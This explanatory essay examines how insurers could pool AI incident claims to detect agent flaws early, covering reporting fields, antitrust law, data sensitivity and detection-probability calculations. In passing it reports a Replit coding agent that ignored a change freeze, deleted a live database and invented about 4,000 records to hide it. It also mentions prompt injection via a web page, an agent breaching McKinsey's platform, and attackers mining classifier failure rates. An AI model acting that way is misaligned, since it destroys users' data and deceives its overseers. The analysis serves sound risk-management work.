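| System | Payment agent, with its version and the model behind it |
| Deployment | In use, not in testing |
| Harm | Financial loss |
| Estimated loss | $300,000 misdirected, $90,000 recovered |
| Who was involved | The firm, its client and the agent's developer |
| Root cause | The agent matched suppliers by name and ignored account numbers |
| Forensic data | Logs of the agent's actions, transcripts with private details removed |
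| Dates, place and sources | March 2 to early April, and so on |

The insurer's own code, "professional error", omits the root cause. Trout and colleagues want investigators to look for causes in the design of the system, in the circumstances, and in the agent's observations, reasoning or actions. They warn against stopping at "the chatbot hallucinated", because poisoned training data and badly written instructions can produce similar mistakes but need different remedies.

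Their list is preliminary, and it lacks two fields that an early warning system would need. One is how much people used the product, which analysts need to calculate a rate. The other is the date the insurer learned of the loss, which they need to correct for reporting lag. Elsewhere, Trout and colleagues do suggest getting usage figures from model providers. AIUC's estimates show why usage matters. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, but its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. According to the blueprint's appendix, however, the underlying data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

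Insurers would also have to fill in the fields consistently. Trout and colleagues want ACORD, which develops standard insurance forms, and the Lloyd's Market Association to write common templates for incidents and claims. The templates do not exist yet, but once they do, language models could fill in many of the fields from adjusters' notes. Reviewers of the plan warned that a form detailed enough for every industry would burden the businesses filling it in, so the likely compromise is to record general kinds of AI failure and leave out industry-specific details. That might even help, because industry codes would separate cases that could have the same underlying fault, such as a payment agent that confuses suppliers and a pharmacy system that confuses drugs.

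For large claims, insurers would encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settled. An investigator would reconstruct what the agent received, decided and did, and might rerun the same prompts on the underlying model to find out whether the fault was in the model or in the software that the customer's supplier had built around it. Some evidence may be gone by then. For example, the agent may have followed instructions hidden in a web page that has since changed.

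This requirement addresses the biggest gap in cyber insurers' files, the missing explanation of the cause. But settlements come late. The bookkeeping firm's client, for example, settled eleven months after the first wrong payment. A rule for large claims would also miss failures that begin with small ones, as those of electric light did in the New England mills. Insurers could catch some of these failures by also investigating a random sample of small claims.

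### A federal database or a public registry

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. CSIS wants the federal government to collect incidents in a database at NIST, the standards agency, with voluntary and mandatory tracks.

The voluntary track would cover routine incidents and copy the reporting system NASA runs for pilots. The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Congress would set the reporting threshold and deadline, and could protect the reports from lawsuits and public records requests. Trout and colleagues also recommend a voluntary database at NIST and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, so a government could adopt both plans. They doubt that any amount of persuasion would get developers to volunteer near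 misses that could hurt their reputations.

CSIS expects the voluntary track to need no legislation. That seems optimistic, because under its plan companies would get a safe harbor in return for their reports, and NIST would need Congress to give it the power to grant one.

CSIS also expects actuaries to estimate how often AI fails once enough incidents accumulate. Voluntary reports alone will not allow that, for the same reason that NASA warns against treating its totals as rates. Another CSIS proposal would help more, because it would let an analyst at least start to count the policies under which an AI loss could produce a claim. Under this proposal, state insurance regulators would set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each line of business, whether their policies cover AI losses, exclude them or do not mention them. Lloyd's of London began to require similar declarations for cyber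 losses in 2019.

According to CSIS, the Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU registry of incidents as infrastructure for the insurance market. A public registry would let outsiders spot what officials miss, as the Wisconsin trooper did with General Motors' ignition switch. New insurers could also use it without contributing claims. But a company has less reason to voluntarily report an embarrassing failure if everyone can read about it, so the registry would probably depend more on mandatory reports.

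CSIS describes "a remarkable consensus" in favor of such databases, and counts Schwarcz and Wolff, Bruegel and the Illinois legislature as part of it. They all want incident data collected, but they disagree about who should collect it and whether reporting should be compulsory. The Illinois law covers only extreme failures by the largest developers. The two most detailed plans are also not entirely independent. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, and one of its staff is among the 37 people who wrote the insurers' blueprint.

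### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who exchange information about their business risk breaking antitrust law, but American insurers have an unusual exemption. According to GAO's *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), a legal opinion from Congress's audit agency, fire insurers began pooling loss records in the nineteenth century to set more accurate prices, because too many of them were going bankrupt. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could regulate insurance. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left most regulation to the states and exempted some of insurers' joint activities from federal antitrust law.

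An activity has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- It is part of the "business of insurance". Courts ask whether it spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether only insurers take part.
- State law regulates it.
- It does not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation.

Pooling claims to set prices fits these conditions well. Projecting future costs together is more controversial. GAO explains that rating organizations, which serve many insurers, combine past losses, estimate losses not yet reported, and then project the total into the future. Until 1990 the largest of them, the Insurance Services Office, also published suggested rates that included insurers' expenses, according to the Cato Institute's *McCarran Ferguson Act Anticompetitive or Procompetitive*.

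An early warning system needs only past losses, so it would be fairly safe legally even if Congress repealed the exemption. Insurance Journal's *Report to Congress* (2005) says that insurers might then still be able to pool historical claims but could no longer project trends together. Congress made a similar distinction in 2021, when it removed most of the exemption for health insurers but let them keep sharing "historical loss data". The U.S. Code's *Suspension until June 30, 1948, of application of certain Federal laws* defines this as claims paid and reserves for reported claims. That clause would therefore not protect health insurers that wanted to pool near misses involving medical AI. Property and casualty insurers, which write most of the policies that might pay for an AI agent's mistakes, keep the full exemption, as JD Supra's *The Scope of McCarran‑Ferguson* confirms.

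Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law does not prevent American insurers from pooling claims. That seems right, but their proposed database would also include data from policyholders and perhaps from model providers. GAO found that since the late 1970s courts have not applied the insurance industry's antitrust exemption to insurers' arrangements with outside suppliers of goods and services. Sharing data with a model provider could still be legal, because antitrust law forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, and sharing a list of failures is very different from fixing prices. But insurers would have to make that case without the exemption.

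Insurers would also have to be careful how they obtained the data. If they all refused to sell a developer fire insurance until it handed over its AI logs, a court could call that a boycott. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators take the lead on agreements about policy wording or minimum safeguards, so that competing insurers do not make them among themselves.

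### Why insurers still hold back

Insurers that keep their claims data private for a pricing advantage are, for now, pricing AI coverage from separate and often thin information. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Testudo relies on data about AI lawsuits, while some technology insurers add AI coverage to a policy and set the price by revenue, headcount and past claims. There seem to be losses to pool. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, Insurance Business reports. That share of respondents doesn't show how many claims there were.

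Trout and colleagues argue that insurers will gain less from hoarding claims data for AI than they did in other markets, because the data lose their value within months. An archive of failures by 2025 models will not give anyone much of an advantage in 2027. But this also means that a claim is worth most to competitors when it is most useful as a warning. Insurers could agree to share their records after a year, when the records no longer had commercial value, but by then they would also be much less useful as warnings.

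Reinsurers may be better placed to start a pool. They take on part of the losses of many insurers, including about half of all cyber premiums, so they could require those insurers to report the details of AI claims in a standard format. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage a pool. Waiting for the market to create one looks less promising. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance scholars quoted by CSIS, think worries about coverage are exaggerated and expect AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did. They may be right about coverage, but cyber insurers sold policies for about two decades before several large ones set up CyberAcuView to pool their data.

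### Are AI losses less sensitive than cyberattacks?

Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS considers AI failures less sensitive than cyberattacks. It argues that disclosing that an AI system approved a fraudulent invoice, for example, gives attackers nothing comparable to an unpatched software flaw.

That is a poor example. In the property managers' case, other fraudsters would learn exactly whom to target from a report that a named agent will change a contractor's bank details after a single email. Trout and colleagues mention the failure rates of classifiers, programs that can block dangerous requests. If the database broke those rates down by type of request, an attacker could see which types were most likely to get through. Trout and colleagues include security flaws in their own list of common failures, and one of their examples is an AI agent that broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform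 and could read and rewrite its database within two hours.

The argument is stronger for mistakes that involve no attacker. A Replit coding agent that had been told to freeze all changes deleted a company's live database and invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. Other customers can learn more from that failure than criminals can. But it isn't always obvious which mistakes are safe to publish. Someone who knew about the bookkeeping firm's agent could register a company with almost the same name as a large supplier to collect payments meant for that supplier.

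Companies also fear lawsuits, as they do after a cyberattack, and the transcripts and logs in the proposed database could contain personal information and trade secrets. Developers will worry that the data make their model look worse than a rival's. Removing the model's name would reassure them, but then nobody could tell which customers were in danger.

Insurers will therefore probably need much the same protections for some AI failures as for cyberattacks. Sentinel's method of leaving the files with the insurers would help. If criminals might exploit a flaw, a pool could also withhold the details until the developer had fixed it, while telling the affected customers at once.

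### How soon a pool would notice a flaw

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new version of a widely used business agent has a flaw that causes 300 harms a month. A pool covering the whole market normally gets 4 claims a month of the same general kind, all from unrelated causes, and raises an alarm if a month's harms lead to 10 or more. If the unrelated claims are independent of one another, the chance of getting exactly k of them is:

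e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If m, the average number of claims per month, is 4, the chance of 10 or more in a month is 0.8%, so false alarms are rare.

Of the 300 harms, 10% become claims, and insurers code 40% of those correctly. That adds 12 claims to the usual 4, for an average of 16. The chance of getting at least 10 is then 96%.

An insurer with a tenth of the market would normally get 0.4 such claims a month, and could set its alarm at three claims for the same risk of a false alarm. The flaw raises its average to 1.6 claims a month. The chances of getting zero, one or two claims are then 20%, 32% and 26%, which leaves a 22% chance of an alarm.

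People also voluntarily report 1% of the harms to a database that normally gets one similar report a month and raises an alarm at five.

| Source | Normal monthly count | Added by the flaw | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm for a given month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, 40% of claims coded correctly | 4 | 12 | 10 | 96% |
| Pool, 10% coded correctly | 4 | 3 | 10 | 17% |
| One insurer with a tenth of the market | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 22% |
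| Voluntary reports | 1 | 3 | 5 | 37% |

Bad coding lowers the chance of detecting the flaw almost as much as having no pool would. The 17% chance is based on a normal count that stays at 4. If insurers coded the unrelated claims just as badly, that count might fall to 1, the pool could set its alarm at 5, and its chance of detection would rise to 37%, the same as for voluntary reports. A shortage of claims would hurt detection just as much. If only 2.5% of harms became claims, the flaw would again add only 3 correctly coded claims a month. Even 10% may be too high, given how few cyber losses insurance covers.

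Ten insurers could get some of the benefit without combining data by telling one another about their alarms. Each has a 22% chance of raising one, so the chance that at least one does is 91%. But they would also have ten times as many opportunities for a false alarm. To lower their combined risk of a false alarm to the pool's 0.8%, each would have to wait for 4 claims, and the chance that any of them noticed the flaw would fall to 56%. The pool does better because it can add up claims that are too few at each company to raise an alarm.

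The largest insurers would gain the least from pooling. An insurer with half the market would normally get 2 such claims a month, could set its alarm at 7, and would have a 69% chance of noticing the flaw on its own. Joining the pool would raise that chance to 96%. The small insurer's chance would rise from 22% to 96%, largely because of other companies' claims.

### The effect of delay

The comparison changes when it includes reporting delays. Suppose every claim reaches the pool four months after the harm, every voluntary report reaches its database after two weeks, and both count records by the month of the harm. The pool would finish counting the first month's claims five months after the flaw appeared. By then, the database would have finished four monthly counts, each of which could have raised an alarm.

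This table gives the chance that each source has raised an alarm, not counting false alarms. The last two columns assume that insurers share the first notice of each loss within a month of the harm.

| Months since the flaw appeared | Voluntary reports | Pool, claims after four months | Pool, notices after one month | Pool, notices after one month but only 20% coded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
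| 2 | 37% | 0% | 96% | 54% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | Over 99% | 79% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | Over 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 96% | Over 99% | 96% |

When the pool's data arrive four months late, the voluntary reports reveal the flaw first 84% of the time, even though the pool is far more likely to reveal it in any one month's records. If insurers share notices after one month, the pool reveals the flaw first about 62% of the time.

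Early notices contain less information, so insurers would probably code them less accurately. The last column assumes that they get only half as many right. The pool still does at least as well as it would by waiting for better records, and it has a better than even chance of an alarm after two months. If only 10% of early notices were coded correctly, the chance of an alarm by the fifth month would be only 52%, and insurers would do better to wait. They could also share the notices early and check them again once they had fuller files.

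Voluntary reports lose their advantage if the harms stay out of the press, either because the failure is dull or because companies settle quietly. If people reported only one harm in a thousand, the database would have about a 1% chance of an alarm each month and a 12% chance over a year. Pooled claims would add most in this situation, because the pool would almost always detect the failure first, even with the four-month delay.

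The example makes detection look easier than it would be for a new failure, because its analysts already know which kind of claim to count. For a new failure, they would have to watch many kinds at once. With 200 categories and an alarm set at 10 claims, they would get one or two false alarms a month. Raising the alarm to 13 would reduce these to about two every three years and still leave an 81% chance of noticing the flaw in a given month. Detection through voluntary reports would worsen more. With an alarm set at 6 reports, the monthly chance would fall from 37% to 21%, and there would still be more than one false alarm a year across the 200 categories.

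The example also undervalues voluntary reports because it considers only their number. An engineer who reads one good account of a failure, such as the PocketOS founder's, may not need four more.

### Whether AI changes too fast for claims

Even a pool that works well may produce its findings too late. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence how insurers set prices and choose safeguards. They admit that many of the lessons will be out of date by then. Allianz adds that losses may lag behind the adoption of AI.

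A company that gives its AI agent too many permissions, or lets it change bank details without a phone call to confirm them, will have the same problem after it switches models. Insurers can use old claims to decide which practices to ask about. Old claims are much less useful for finding a flaw in one version of a model that the developer will soon replace.

The best reply is that insurers can get information long before a claim closes. Cyber insurers already run 24-hour hotlines, and Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do the same, with technical teams on call. If the property managers' agents were still sending money to the fraudster, then to stop the payments, such a team would have to work out roughly what was going wrong. It might know the cause within hours, while the adjuster was still waiting for documents. A pool could ask for a few facts on the day of the call, such as the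 product and version, what it did, when the problem started and whether it was still happening.

Calls like this will include mistakes, duplicates and losses that turn out to be unrelated to AI. The pool would have to treat the calls as a reason to investigate, much as State Farm did with its calls about tires, and use only the final figures for pricing.

The greater risk is that nobody writes the information down, because the technical teams would join the lawyer-led system that cyber insurers use now. Trout and colleagues want governments to change the liability and court disclosure rules that reward companies for hiding their findings. Until then, an insurer could write a policy that requires a short factual notice, though a plaintiff might still obtain it.

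Hotlines also work only for failures that somebody notices. Even if the bookkeeping firm's insurer had shared its notice the same day, the pool would have received it fifteen weeks after the first error. Using software to monitor the agent's logs for unusual behavior would detect silent failures faster. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask customers about such monitoring and require them to log near misses. A rule that flagged payments to a supplier whose account number did not match might have caught the firm's problem in the first week.

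When people spot a harm quickly, sharing early notices could let a pool raise an alarm in time to prevent further harm. If the developer in the invented example replaced the flawed version after three months, the agent would have caused 900 harms, and a pool that relied on four-month-old claims would raise its alarm two months after the last harm. A pool that received notices within a month would probably raise its alarm after two months, early enough to prevent up to 300 of the harms.
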